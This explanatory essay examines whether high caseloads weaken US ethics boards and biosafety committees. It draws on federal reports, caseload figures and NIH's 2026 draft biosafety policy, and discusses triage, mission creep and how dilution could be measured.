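# How High Caseloads Affect Committees That Screen Risky Research

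## What screening committees do, and how volume might weaken them

A committee usually has to approve the plan before researchers at a US university or hospital test a drug on volunteers or put a new gene into a virus. Two kinds of committee do most of this work. An institutional review board (IRB), often called an ethics board, reviews research on human subjects. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with engineered genetic material and, at many institutions, other biological hazards. Most proposals that reach either committee are fairly safe, but a few are not. Members have limited time to tell them apart, so reviewing a harmless questionnaire leaves less time for a risky drug trial. Dilution occurs when safe proposals take up so much time that dangerous ones get less attention. Whether this happens, and how badly, matters to anyone who sets up such a committee,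 including the governments and companies now deciding who should review AI systems.

*Institutional Review Boards* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 1998), a report by the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined the latest IRB meetings at six academic health centers. The meetings typically lasted about two and a half hours. On average, the agenda held 18 new proposals, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments to studies and 21 reports of adverse events. Divided evenly, that would allow about 100 seconds for each of the 91 items. The real division was surely less even, and at many boards an assigned reviewer had studied each plan beforehand and summarized it for the rest. Still, a board that spent its whole meeting on the 18 new proposals would have had little more than eight minutes for each.

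### Who sits on the committees and what they can refuse

The United States has about 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Many members are physicians or professors who volunteer their time. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General warned that hospitals' pressure on physicians to earn income was reducing that time.

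A board may approve a study, demand changes first, or refuse it. It may later suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has not. Before approving a study, the members must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Under the same rules, an IRB judges a proposal's danger by the harm it could do to participants, and should leave aside the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

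An IBC considers a wider set of risks, including those to laboratory staff, the surrounding community and the environment. These committees date from 1976, when the first federal guidelines for recombinant DNA research required funded institutions to set them up, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Most IBCs now also oversee other dangerous biological work, such as storing deadly pathogens, although the National Institutes of Health (NIH) does not require it. The current guidelines, from NIH (2024), call for at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The lead researcher first assesses the risk. The committee then judges for itself what level of containment the work needs, from Biosafety Level 1 to the far stricter Level 4, and whether the facilities, procedures and training are adequate. Some work cannot start until the committee approves it.

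### Trigger, triage and the levels of review

A trigger is the rule that decides which proposals must go to a committee. An IRB's trigger is, roughly, any systematic study that aims at generalizable knowledge and gathers information from or about living people. An IBC's trigger is the use of recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that someone has joined together or made in a laboratory. Neither trigger depends on how dangerous the work is, so committees receive safe proposals by design, and a second step is meant to give those proposals lighter treatment.

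That second step is triage, a quick first sorting to decide how much review each proposal gets. IRBs base this decision on whether the research is minimal-risk, meaning that the foreseeable harm or discomfort is no greater than people encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. *Tip Sheet*, a guide for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lists ordinary blood draws, ultrasound and most MRI scans as examples.

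An IRB can then handle a proposal at three levels. Exempt research, such as an anonymous survey, is excused from most or all committee review. Someone must still decide whether it qualifies, and GAO cites federal guidance that this person should not be the investigator. Delegated review, which the IRB rules call expedited review, is for listed kinds of minimal-risk research, such as taking small blood samples from healthy adults. The chair or one or more experienced members can approve it without the full committee. A trial of a new drug with serious side effects would go to full review, where members discuss and vote on the proposal at a meeting with a majority present.

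Under the eCFR rules for delegated review, the reviewer may approve a study or require changes, but only the full board may refuse it. This could encourage haste, because a busy reviewer with doubts can close the file today by approving the study, while referring it to the board adds to a crowded agenda.

Triage also involves more judgment than the definitions suggest. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* describes sending the same protocol, a trial of online teaching modules, to the IRBs of seven medical schools. One board required full review, four used expedited review and two declared the study exempt. The sample is small, but it shows that the same hazard can take up different amounts of members' time.

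IBCs sort their work differently. Some of it is exempt, such as buying genetically altered mice. Other experiments may begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, such as work at the lowest containment level in which every component comes from harmless bacteria, but the committee must still review and approve them afterwards. Putting new genes into a pathogen needs the committee's approval before work begins, and a few experiments, such as deliberately giving a microbe a drug resistance that could undermine treatment, need NIH's approval as well. IBCs lack the middle level, delegated review. NIH (2026) confirms that the current guidelines do not permit it, so even low-risk registrations take up the committee's time. A draft policy that NIH released in August 2026 would permit delegated review for listed classes of experiment, including work with genetically modified microbes from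 the lowest risk group.

Some IBCs already use the word "triage" in a narrower sense. At Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Institutional Biosafety Committee*, a subgroup meets a week before the monthly meeting to look for missing information. This saves the full committee from discussing incomplete paperwork, but the full committee still votes on every registration.

### Delay, rubber-stamping and missed hazards

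The claim that volume weakens a committee may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

Delay is the easiest effect to measure, since it requires only the dates on which proposals arrived and left. It sets back researchers and patients who might benefit from the results. But delay does not by itself make anyone less safe, and a committee can be slow because it is careful.

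Rubber-stamping, or approval without substantive examination, is hard to detect. A high approval rate is weak evidence of it, because most proposals may deserve approval. Silence in the meeting is also weak evidence. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that members may have nothing to discuss because the proposal is straightforward. Better evidence would be whether anyone read the protocol closely and looked into its particular risks. The consequences of rubber-stamping also depend on which proposals go unexamined, and perhaps nobody is worse off if they are all questionnaires about study habits.

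A missed hazard is a dangerous proposal that a committee approves without the changes that would have made it acceptable. Rubber-stamping can cause this, but a committee can also discuss a proposal at length and miss the hazard because nobody present understands the science.

In a 1998 inquiry, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that boards reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise", and that members were often too rushed to deliberate properly. The office also stated that it had neither documented nor suggested widespread harm to research subjects. Its report is good evidence of haste and fair evidence of rubber-stamping, but it provides almost no evidence about how many hazards the boards missed.

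### The rival prediction: too much scrutiny of safe work

Some critics expect high caseloads to go with excessive scrutiny of safe research, a complaint familiar from the Illinois White Paper, a 2005 critique of ethics boards. Fear drives this scrutiny, because a board that approves a study in which someone dies can expect an investigation, whereas few people will ask why it delayed a survey for two months. Outside inspections may also encourage excessive scrutiny. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General found that inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrated on matters such as attendance, complete minutes and the elements of the consent form. A cautious board has reason to focus on what inspectors check, and every added proposal brings another consent form to get right.

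But inspections are rare. GAO counted an average of 133 FDA inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the office that enforces the HHS rules aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. If fear drives boards, that fear must come almost entirely from how bad the consequences would be.

Excessive scrutiny can cause dilution within the same committee. When hours are fixed, extra time spent on safe proposals either lengthens the queue or leaves less time for dangerous ones. The same thing can happen within a single review if members spend their time on the wording of a consent form and never discuss the drug's dose.

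Lidz and colleagues found something close to this pattern in 104 protocol reviews by 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which summarizes their study, the boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. Yet in 21% of the reviews of studies above minimal risk, nobody addressed how to minimize the risk, and half of the reviews included no comparison of risks with benefits. Consent forms often need correction, so the 88% figure does not measure wasted effort, and reviewers may have settled some safety questions with the investigator before the meeting. The figures also do not tie the pattern to caseload, since a board with ten proposals a year might behave the same way.

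The two accounts differ on what would happen if half of the safe proposals disappeared. If volume is the problem, members should spend the time saved on the dangerous proposals and catch more hazards, but they may just check the remaining consent forms twice if the problem is fear.

### What would count as evidence of dilution

The test for dilution is whether a committee catches the same kind of dangerous proposal less often when its caseload is larger. To catch a proposal is to refuse it or demand a change that deals with the hazard. A screening step's sensitivity is the share of dangerous proposals that it flags.

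A test for dilution has to compare the share of dangerous proposals a committee catches (its sensitivity), not the number it misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee receives 500 proposals in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and catches 8. Some years later it receives 1,000, of which 20 are dangerous, and catches 16. It now misses four dangerous proposals instead of two, but its sensitivity is still 80%, so there has been no dilution. If it had caught only 12 of the 20, its sensitivity would have fallen to 60%. Dilution could explain that drop, but so could newer hazards being harder to spot, so the comparison must hold the kind of danger constant.

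Committees do not have these figures. In their files, a dangerous study that happens to hurt nobody looks the same as a safe one. GAO found that federal agencies had never assessed how well IRBs protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. In 1998, the Inspector General's staff asked IRB officials how they knew their work was effective. The officials mostly pointed to a lack of serious problems or complaints.

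Planted proposals can test how well a committee screens research because the tester knows the right answer in advance. In an undercover investigation reported in 2009, GAO staff contacted three independent IRBs, which have no affiliation with the institutions that do the research, and one approved a protocol for a medical device that did not exist. The investigation showed that a board could miss a planted problem, but not why, since it did not compare busy boards with idle ones. To test whether high caseloads weaken screening, investigators could send the same planted proposal to similar committees with different caseloads, or to one committee in a quiet month and again in a busy one.

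Any such comparison also has to separate caseload from three other causes of poor review. A committee may lack expertise in the science. Its members may have a conflict of interest, for example because the institution earns money from the studies they judge. Or it may have too few staff to give even a modest number of proposals enough time. In practice, heavy caseloads and these problems tend to occur together. The academic health centers that the HHS Office of Inspector General visited had heavy caseloads, but commercial sponsors also supplied up to half of their research funding, and many boards there and elsewhere struggled to find people who could assess new techniques such as gene testing. Comparing a large center with a small hospital therefore mixes the effect of caseload with the effects of these other problems. Scandals are no easier to interpret, even one as thoroughly investigated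 as the case that led regulators to suspend federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins in 2001.

Thin staffing is the hardest to separate from caseload, because both reduce the hours available per proposal, but the remedies differ. NIH has invited institutions to reassess whether their IBCs get as much support as the committees for human subjects and animal research. More support would help an understaffed committee even if every proposal it reviewed were dangerous, whereas cutting the number of safe proposals would not, because there would be none to cut. The best way to isolate the effect of caseload is to follow one committee as the number of safe proposals rises or falls while its members, budget and sponsors stay the same. If the committee misses the same planted hazard just as often with half as many proposals to review, the problem is probably who the reviewers are or whom they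 answer to.

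## How ethics boards came to review so much minimal-risk research

Ethics boards came to review more low-risk research over several decades, as their scope grew from medical experiments to include interviews, surveys, oral history and existing data sets. Institutions set up the first boards in the 1960s to review medical and biological research, after scandals over harmful, federally funded experiments, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. In 1981, federal rules extended the boards' reach to all research that involves human subjects and aims to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", according to BioEdge's *Medical Ethics and Mission Creep*. That definition can cover an interview with a retired steelworker as well as a drug trial. In 1991, several federal agencies adopted a shared version of the rules, known as the Common Rule.

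Critics call this spread mission creep, meaning that a committee reviews work outside its original purpose. Some people use the phrase more loosely. *Institutional Review Boards in Crisis*, in The Scientist, applies it to any increase in a board's duties without more money. By that definition, a board with twice as many cancer trials and the same budget would have mission creep, even though safe proposals didn't cause its overwork.

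Boards also began to look at each proposal in more detail, which can increase their workload even when the number of proposals does not grow. *Regulating Creativity* (2007), a law review article, says their control has expanded "broadly as well as deeply". Morris, Jussim and colleagues complain in *Science Is the Thing* (2025) that protocols have grown longer and that boards now examine details nobody thought worth reviewing ten years ago. In 2020 Morris asked Yale's board to approve using a new PET scanner in place of an old one. A board member added a warning that replacing any MRI scanners would need another committee's approval, although Morris had not proposed to replace any.

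### The Illinois White Paper

The best-known statement of the complaint is the Illinois White Paper, *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects*, which a University of Illinois research center released in late 2005. It grew out of an invitational conference on research outside biomedicine, and its main author was C.K. Gunsalus, a professor of law and medicine at the university. The American Historical Association (2006) summarized its argument that boards spend their energy on low-risk research and often reject proposals unnecessarily, which threatens academic freedom and draws resources away from the research that most needs oversight.

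Gunsalus also argued that red tape had bred contempt among researchers instead of teaching them why ethical conduct matters. That contempt could affect safety even when boards have enough time for reviews. A board learns about a study mainly from the person who runs it, and an investigator who thinks the process is silly may tell the board less.

The White Paper blamed unclear definitions, the application of federal requirements to research without federal funding, exaggerated precautions against federal shutdowns, and fear of lawsuits. It also blamed a system that rewarded boards for documenting procedures rather than for working through hard ethical questions. *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* reports that Gunsalus and the other contributors wanted more data on what boards do, more specific guidance from the federal office that oversees them, a collection of good local practices,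 and an end to the review of journalism and oral history. They also wanted boards to sort proposals by risk, so that not every project got the same scrutiny.

Five years later, Gunsalus thought the discussion had moved forward but solutions were still hard to find. In *Victims in Our Own Minds* (2007), which drew on archives and fieldwork at American universities, Stark had considered researchers' frustrations justified but doubted that campaigning would change the federal rules. The government did eventually widen the exemptions, in a revision of the Common Rule that took effect in 2019.

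In 2006 Gunsalus and colleagues argued again, in a short *Science* article, that the system now produced both overregulation and underprotection. They added that boards worry about the one case in a thousand that might slip through and overlook the burden they impose on the other 999.

Gunsalus (2004) paired overregulation with underprotection before the White Paper did, but meant something different. *The Nanny State Meets the Inner Lawyer* contrasted overreaching review inside universities with risky, unregulated experiments outside them. Taking every survey off a university board's agenda would do nothing for the people in those experiments. The later claim was that reviewing surveys weakens protection in drug trials because a single overloaded system handles both. Evidence for the 2004 version therefore does not support the dilution claim.

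"One in a thousand" was a figure of speech, not a measured rate. But if it were accurate and each review took two hours, a board would spend 2,000 hours on review for every harmful study it received. If it recognized the harm only half the time, it would spend 4,000 hours for each one it caught. That much time is not worth spending to prevent an awkward half hour, but it may be to prevent a prison sentence, and the remark does not specify which kind of harm boards are guarding against.

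The critics had examples of boards obstructing harmless research, and so did others. *Do IRBs Pass the Minimal Harm Test?*, an article in a psychology journal, describes boards delaying or thwarting research that could not conceivably have posed more than minimal risk. Such cases show that this sometimes happens, but not how often, and the White Paper's own first recommendation was to collect concrete information about the scope of the problem. The critics also inferred that mission creep takes resources from the riskiest research, because time is limited and hours spent reviewing surveys must be taken from other work. That may well be right, but it needed evidence about which work lost the hours.

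### Why low-risk proposals keep arriving

Susan Rose, who directed the office that protects research subjects at the University of Southern California, says in *Mission Creep* that the definitions of "research" and "human subjects" are so general that many activities can fall inside or outside them. No central office settles the doubtful cases in advance. The *IRB Final Report* of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) explains that policy makers chose local enforcement, so each institution's board decides for itself. Even a project that reanalyzes old hospital records, with no patient contact, can come under the rules, because the records may hold identifiable private information about living people.

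"Harm" can be interpreted just as broadly. The federal exemption for surveys and interviews may not apply if a leak of the answers could expose people to criminal or civil liability, or damage their finances, employability or reputation. Almost any honest answer about one's boss could damage one's employability if the boss read it. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, boards have read this limit so expansively that the exemption has been narrow in practice.

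Institutions also choose to review research that the government does not pay for. The Common Rule applies to federally funded research, but an institution that takes federal money must promise to protect the subjects of all its research. It can make that promise without applying the federal rules to every study. Morris and colleagues cite a 2006 count by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who found that at least 174 institutions had chosen not to apply them to everything. A university that opts out can still review such studies, and research without federal funding makes up much of what boards see. The Cato Institute article reports that nearly 80% of the projects before the University of Chicago's social science board had private or personal funding or none. AAHRPP (2022), the association that accredits research protection programs, reported that 58% of research at the median academic institution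 was internally funded or unfunded. At Minnesota, 40% of the 4,738 active non-exempt studies in January 2026 had sponsored funding, according to the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics*.

Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers, says the university's board regularly tells investigators whose social science has no federal funding to stop, so that they do not recruit more participants than planned. Having one more person fill in a questionnaire poses very little risk.

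The critics' legal point is sound, but funding is a poor guide to danger. A physician who tries an unusual combination of drugs with little money may put people at far greater risk than a sociologist with a large federal grant. FDA rules cover many drug and device trials regardless of who pays for them. But if boards reviewed only federally funded research, other risky work, such as an untested form of psychotherapy, could go unreviewed along with the safe studies.

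Fear also pushes boards to review more than they need to. Rose thinks people "have overreacted out of fear of missing something". Wendy Baldwin, then the executive vice president for research at the University of Kentucky, told The Scientist that boards were under pressure from other staff at their institutions, regulators, the media and the public. When regulators suspend a university's research, as they did at Johns Hopkins in 2001, people whose own studies were blameless lose work too, so administrators have reason to prefer an unnecessary review to a missing one. Lawsuits create a similar incentive, because a file of careful correspondence is useful in court. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who run or criticize the system. It makes the motive believable, but it cannot separate the effect of fear from that of vague definitions. The two probably reinforce each other, because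 a vague rule does little harm when the person applying it is relaxed about it.

Even a generous exemption creates paperwork, since someone still has to confirm that each project qualifies. In AAHRPP's figures for 2021, the median wait for that confirmation was 12 days. At Indiana University, the median was 8 days for 525 exempt protocols in the last quarter of the 2024 fiscal year, though one took 99. These are calendar days, and a file may spend most of them in a queue, so the figures reflect the researcher's wait better than the reviewer's work.

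### What the caseload looks like now

Recent figures leave little doubt that boards classify most new proposals as low-risk. According to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), 67% of reviews at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs were exempt, 23% were delegated and 3% went to the full board. The rest were mostly withdrawn applications and projects that turned out not to be human-subjects research. The pattern was similar at Indiana University, even though it has a large medical school. In the same quarter as its 525 exempt protocols, it had 134 delegated reviews and 35 full ones, so exempt and delegated work made up 95% of the total.

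National data are harder to interpret. In AAHRPP's 2021 data, the median academic institution had 662 active studies under delegated review and 225 under full review, and had granted 290 exemptions in the previous year. These figures can't be meaningfully added, because each is a separate median and the exemptions cover twelve months of decisions, while the other two figures count every study still open. Counting open studies also explains why full review looks so much more common here than at Indiana. A drug trial may stay open for years and need oversight throughout, so risky studies make up a larger share of a board's open studies than of its new submissions.

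Counting proposals also overstates how much time the safe ones take. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exempt protocol takes one hour, a delegated review three hours and a full review twenty. Indiana's quarter would then have needed 525 hours for exempt work, 402 for delegated review and 700 for full review. Full reviews would make up 5% of the proposals but 43% of the hours. This estimate leaves out amendments to studies. Indiana handled 1,269 of them in the quarter, nearly twice the number of new protocols. Minnesota's board also receives 600 to 700 replies from investigators each month on top of its ordinary submissions.

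Who spends these hours also matters. At Minnesota, experienced staff make the exempt determinations, and only the riskier studies reach a convened meeting. A thousand more exempt surveys there would burden the office but might not shorten the discussion of a drug trial.

Many institutions also split the work among several boards. In AAHRPP's data, 26% of academic institutions had one internal board and the rest had two or more. Some of these boards, like Chicago's social science board, specialize by field, so surveys never take up the time of members who review cancer trials. The number of boards tends to rise with the caseload. Institutions with one board had a median of 641 active studies, and those with four had a median of 2,871, or about 720 per board. Some of those studies went to outside boards, so the true load per board was lower.

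Staffing has not kept pace in the same way. Institutions with 500 active studies or fewer had a median of about 90 studies per staff member, while those with more than 4,000 had about 262. Larger offices may simply be more efficient, with better software and specialized staff. But if safe proposals do crowd out dangerous ones, the first places to look, given these figures, are the office, where staff check applications before any member sees them, and small institutions where one board reviews everything. The White Paper's claim is weakest for large medical centers with specialized boards, where much of the most dangerous research takes place.

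### The case for reviewing low-risk work

The survey exemption has a limit because people can lose a job or a marriage if their answers are disclosed. These harms are easy to underrate for anyone who thinks of research risk as physical injury. If nurses were surveyed about stealing medication, a leaked spreadsheet of their answers could end careers. Existing data raise a similar problem, since combining two files without names may identify the people in them.

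One real example comes from oral history, which the White Paper wanted to free from review. Researchers on a Boston College project recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who expected the tapes to stay closed until they died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, subpoenaed some of the recordings for a murder investigation. A board might have asked beforehand whether the college could keep its promise if a court ordered it to release the tapes, though it might not have thought to. The project was unusually dangerous among many harmless ones, so it also fits the critics' remark about the one case in a thousand.

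Investigators are poorly placed to spot these problems in their own work. They know they mean well, they want the study to start, and they may have asked the same questions so often that the questions no longer seem intrusive. An outsider with no stake in the result may notice what they miss. It is also hard to let safe work skip review, because nobody can be sure a proposal is safe until someone has looked at it. Both arguments support a quick look by a second person, but they are much weaker grounds for weeks of correspondence afterwards.

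Dena Davis, who has served on five IRBs, goes further in a guest post for PRIM&R, a professional association for people who work in research ethics. Davis argues that boards should refuse even low-risk studies if they offer no possible benefit, especially when the subjects are children. Davis describes a graduate student who wanted to learn how class size affects pupils by asking them whether they paid better attention in a large English class or a small math class. The classes also differed in subject and teacher, so the answers could not have isolated the effect of size. Davis voted no. The other members agreed that the study was weak, but asked why that mattered when it carried almost no risk.

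They had a point, since the children stood to lose a little time and Davis concedes that a board may not be best suited to defending academic rigor. A reader of the post objected that boards misdirect their effort when they police the quality of minimal-risk science, because this protects nobody. Still, a worthless study has no benefit to justify even a small imposition on its participants. An adviser or a department could judge the study's worth before the proposal reached the board.

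Morris and colleagues propose ten principles to curb such interventions. Boards would be more transparent, justify their assessments of risk, and accept limits on how far they try to reduce it. But not all of their examples involve safe research. In 2006 Morris asked Indiana University's board for permission to be a subject in his own brain-imaging study, in front of his students. The board asked "How will the investigator consent himself?" and approved the plan only after the semester had ended. The question was clumsy, and the students missed a lesson because of the delay. But the study involved intravenous alcohol and a PET scan, which requires an injection of radioactive material, and boards were set up to review experiments of that kind.

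## What fills the caseload of biosafety committees

Biosafety committees, like ethics boards, receive a lot of safe work. Ethics boards receive it partly because the definition of research on human subjects is vague, but biosafety committees have a clearer trigger for review, the use of engineered genetic material. That trigger comes from the NIH Guidelines, the federal rules that set out the committees' duties.

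A student who puts the gene for a fluorescent protein into harmless bacteria may therefore have to register the experiment with the committee, although the guidelines do not require registration for growing unmodified tuberculosis bacteria. Workplace safety law and other federal rules may still apply to the tuberculosis work, but they do not require an IBC to review it.

Reviewing everything made by joining DNA from different species made more sense in 1976, when scientists did not yet know whether the technique would create new dangers. Since then, cloning has become routine enough to be taught in introductory courses, while growing a deadly natural germ is as dangerous as ever.

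### Six classes of experiment

Section III of the guidelines sorts the covered work into six classes, III-A to III-F. The few experiments in III-A and III-B need approval from both NIH and the local committee. III-A covers giving a microbe a medically important drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally. III-B mainly concerns genes for toxins that kill at doses below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. III-C covers gene transfer into people, such as a gene therapy trial, which needs the committee's approval before it begins.

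III-D experiments need the committee's approval before they start. They include much of the work that clearly deserves a committee's time, such as modifying a pathogen, moving a pathogen's DNA into a harmless host, and many experiments with infectious viruses. They also include growing more than ten liters of modified organisms, even harmless ones.

Experiments in class III-E may start once the committee has been notified, with approval afterwards. Cloning in *E. coli* BL21, a common strain for producing proteins, normally belongs here. III-F lists the experiments that are exempt from review. One of the most useful exemptions covers most small-scale cloning in *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that survives poorly in the human gut.

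The K-12 and BL21 strains are both harmless to healthy people, but a researcher who switches from K-12 to BL21 to get more protein goes from no federally required review to a decision by the full committee. Exempt K-12 projects still create some work because, as with exempt surveys, someone has to decide that they qualify. Some institutions ask researchers to register exempt cloning so that a biosafety officer can confirm the exemption.

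Most IBCs also review work they aren't required to, such as experiments with unmodified pathogens. This is mission creep in the strict sense. Ethics boards that spread into oral history mostly added safe work, but an IBC that takes on tuberculosis experiments adds some of the most dangerous work on campus. If the committee later had to shorten its agenda, it could legally drop those experiments but would still have to review harmless cloning in the E. coli strain BL21.

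### What is known about workload and staffing

There are far fewer national figures on the registrations and staffing of IBCs than on the caseloads and staffing of ethics boards. Nobody seems to publish yearly medians for IBCs as AAHRPP does for ethics boards. More data may become available, because IBCs must now post the minutes of every meeting held since June 1, 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, and outsiders can count the items in them.

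The evidence so far is mostly testimony. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026 and sent NIH a selection of their comments. One respondent cited current "staffing issues" as a reason to keep every option available. Another wrote that biosafety staff could do proper risk assessments if they had the people, resources and connections, which implies that some cannot do them now. A third wanted institutions to stop giving safety leadership to existing employees as a secondary task.

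These comments make understaffing plausible but don't show how common it is, because people who answer a survey about reforming a rule probably have complaints about it. The comments also don't distinguish thin staffing from high caseloads. One respondent feared rubber-stamping but blamed administrators with "absolutely zero lab experience", which is a problem of expertise rather than caseload.

The evidence on how well committees perform is even weaker. One respondent, whose comment drew nine likes from other participants, urged NIH to look harder at how it checks that each registered IBC is effective, and complained that institutions interpret laboratory safety in wildly different ways. If that is right, the same experiment may get quite different precautions at two institutions, but the comment does not show which committee would be wrong.

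NIH's draft biosafety policy may produce better data. *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes that the agency publish a yearly summary of laboratory incidents and that a national center collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use those reports to punish an institution unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment. Someone would still have to check the committee's file to learn whether a reviewer had overlooked the hazard.

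### The draft policy of August 2026

The draft, released on August 19, 2026, would replace the NIH Guidelines. NIH wants it to cover all biohazards and to remove red tape for low-risk research. The first aim would tend to raise a committee's caseload and the second to lower it, so the net effect depends on the details.

The draft would cover biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of several materials, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, and toxins. The rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project.

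NIH ranks microbes in four Risk Groups. Group 1 microbes do not make healthy adults ill, while Group 4 microbes cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. The draft uses these groups to help sort research into three levels of approval. At the highest level, both NIH and the IBC must approve the work. This level includes new or emerging agents that have no established containment level, and first requests to handle a Group 3 or 4 agent under weaker containment than usual. At the middle level, the full IBC must approve the work. At the lowest level, one member or a subgroup may approve it on the committee's behalf, or refer a doubtful case to the full IBC.

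The table compares the two sets of rules, drawing on the draft and on a summary of changes from NIH.

| Research | Present guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale cloning of a harmless gene in *E. coli* K-12 | Exempt | Approval before work starts, by one member or a subgroup |
| The same cloning in *E. coli* BL21 | Starts on notice; full committee approves afterwards | Approval before work starts, by one member or a subgroup |
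| Unmodified *Staphylococcus aureus* (Group 2) | Not covered | Approval before work starts, by one member or a subgroup |
| Unmodified tuberculosis bacteria (Group 3) | Not covered | Full committee, before work starts |
| Adding a gene to *Salmonella* (Group 2) | Full committee, before work starts | Full committee, before work starts |
| Using weaker containment for a Group 2 agent | NIH approval | Full committee |
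| Genetically modified plants | Approval or notice, depending on the experiment | Not covered |

The draft's effect on routine cloning therefore depends on the strain. For K-12, it adds a review where federal rules now require none. For BL21, it replaces a discussion by the full committee with a lighter review. This saves members' time but may delay the researcher, because work that can now start on the day of the notice would have to wait for approval.

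NIH may not intend to end the K-12 exemption. An institution could argue that a fluorescent protein in K-12 poses no "known or potential risk to human health" and so falls outside the draft. But the list of work for delegated review includes all genetically modified Group 1 agents, and a note beside it exempts only unmodified ones. The draft adds to the confusion by defining a biological agent as one that causes human disease, which Group 1 agents generally do not. The draft, read most naturally, ends the exemption. A sentence in the final policy could restore it, which might affect whether hundreds of projects at a large university need approval.

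The draft could add reviews and still save time. A hypothetical university has 200 projects, of which 100 involve cloning in K-12, 60 cloning in BL21, 30 unmodified Group 2 germs and 10 modified pathogens. If its committee reviews only what federal rules require, 70 of these projects now go to the full committee. Under the draft, only 10 would, and individual members or subgroups could approve the other 190.

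If a full review takes five hours of members' combined time and a delegated review takes one, the committee's workload falls from 350 hours to 240. If a delegated review takes two hours, the workload rises to 430 hours. It stays the same if a delegated review takes about an hour and 35 minutes. An institution that already checks exempt cloning and unmodified pathogens voluntarily would do better, because it would add few new reviews and still take 60 projects off the full committee's agenda.

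In either case, the modified pathogens would no longer be on the same agenda as 60 harmless cloning projects. That should let members give the pathogens more attention, provided the delegated reviewers spot any dangerous project that someone has filed as routine.

The draft would also create work that isn't included in a count of new projects. Approvals would last at most three years, after which researchers would have to resubmit their projects for review. At the invented university, that would mean about 67 repeat reviews a year if every project continued. The committee would also have to look into lesser incidents, including every bite, scratch or escape by an animal in covered research at the two lowest containment levels, and post a report of each incident on a public website.

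Committees would probably be busiest at the start. The policy would apply to existing research six months after NIH publishes the final version, so laboratories that have never submitted their work with unmodified pathogens to an IBC would all need approval at about the same time. Committees could spread out the work by starting reviews early if they knew which projects to expect.

NIH closed the comment period on October 19, 2026, and was still considering the draft in mid-November, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes. The present guidelines stay in force until a final version takes effect. Even if NIH published the final version in December, IBCs could not start delegating reviews under it before June 2027.

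### What biosafety staff asked for

ABSA International sent its recommendations in March 2026, five months before the draft appeared. It wanted a wider scope too, including unmodified Group 2 pathogens and toxins, but it would have lightened the review of common work more than NIH now proposes.

ABSA suggested three tiers of review. In the lowest, registration alone or a quick check by the biosafety officer would be enough for work such as cloning a harmless reporter gene, which makes a cell glow or change color. A designated member would review the middle tier, which includes well-understood changes to Group 2 microbes and standard trials of CAR-T therapy, in which doctors use a patient's modified immune cells to attack cancer. The full committee would review work with Group 3 and 4 agents, organisms resistant to several drugs, and new or complex procedures.

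NIH's draft is stricter on both kinds of common work. A person would have to approve the reporter gene experiment before it started, and the full committee would have to discuss a routine change to *Salmonella*. CAR-T trials would probably stay with the full committee, because the draft assigns it products that can integrate into a patient's DNA.

The disagreement over Group 2 matters most for safety. These germs make people ill, and a small genetic change can make one harder to treat, so there is reason to have several people review it. But a committee that has approved the same change to the same bacterium thirty times is unlikely to learn much from discussing it again. ABSA would send a Group 2 project to the full committee if the institution did not commonly review that agent or procedure. Members would then spend their time on the projects they are likely to know least about, but the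 same experiment could get a full review at one university and a single reviewer at another.

ABSA also asked for support and funding comparable to what committees for human subjects and animal research receive. It opposed any rule that biosafety officers must hold advanced degrees or professional credentials, because people often cannot earn the credentials until mid-career and may not be able to afford them. It complained that limits on how far community members may live from the institution shrink the pool of volunteers.

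These requests deserve some skepticism because they come from a profession asking about its own budget and status, but they are consistent with what the draft demands. NIH acknowledges that institutions will need resources to carry out the policy, but the draft mainly offers guidance and reference material. A template for minutes may save a coordinator an afternoon of work, but people will still have to review the protocols.

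### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The draft's list of experiments that need NIH's approval omits giving microbes drug resistance, which comes first on the list in the present guidelines. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued a month before the draft, now covers that danger. It bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research.

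The ban covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, making it resist a useful drug, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. "Potential" gain-of-function research, which could lead to such an outcome, may receive funding only after a national board has reviewed it to confirm that it does not meet the definition of banned research.

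Unlike the trigger in the NIH Guidelines, which depends on the technique, this one depends on what an experiment might produce. Dangerous projects can't be identified until someone has asked about every project, so the policy requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to evaluate all their life sciences research. The policy defines life sciences to include every discipline of biology, so a study of bird migration needs an evaluation as much as an experiment with influenza does.

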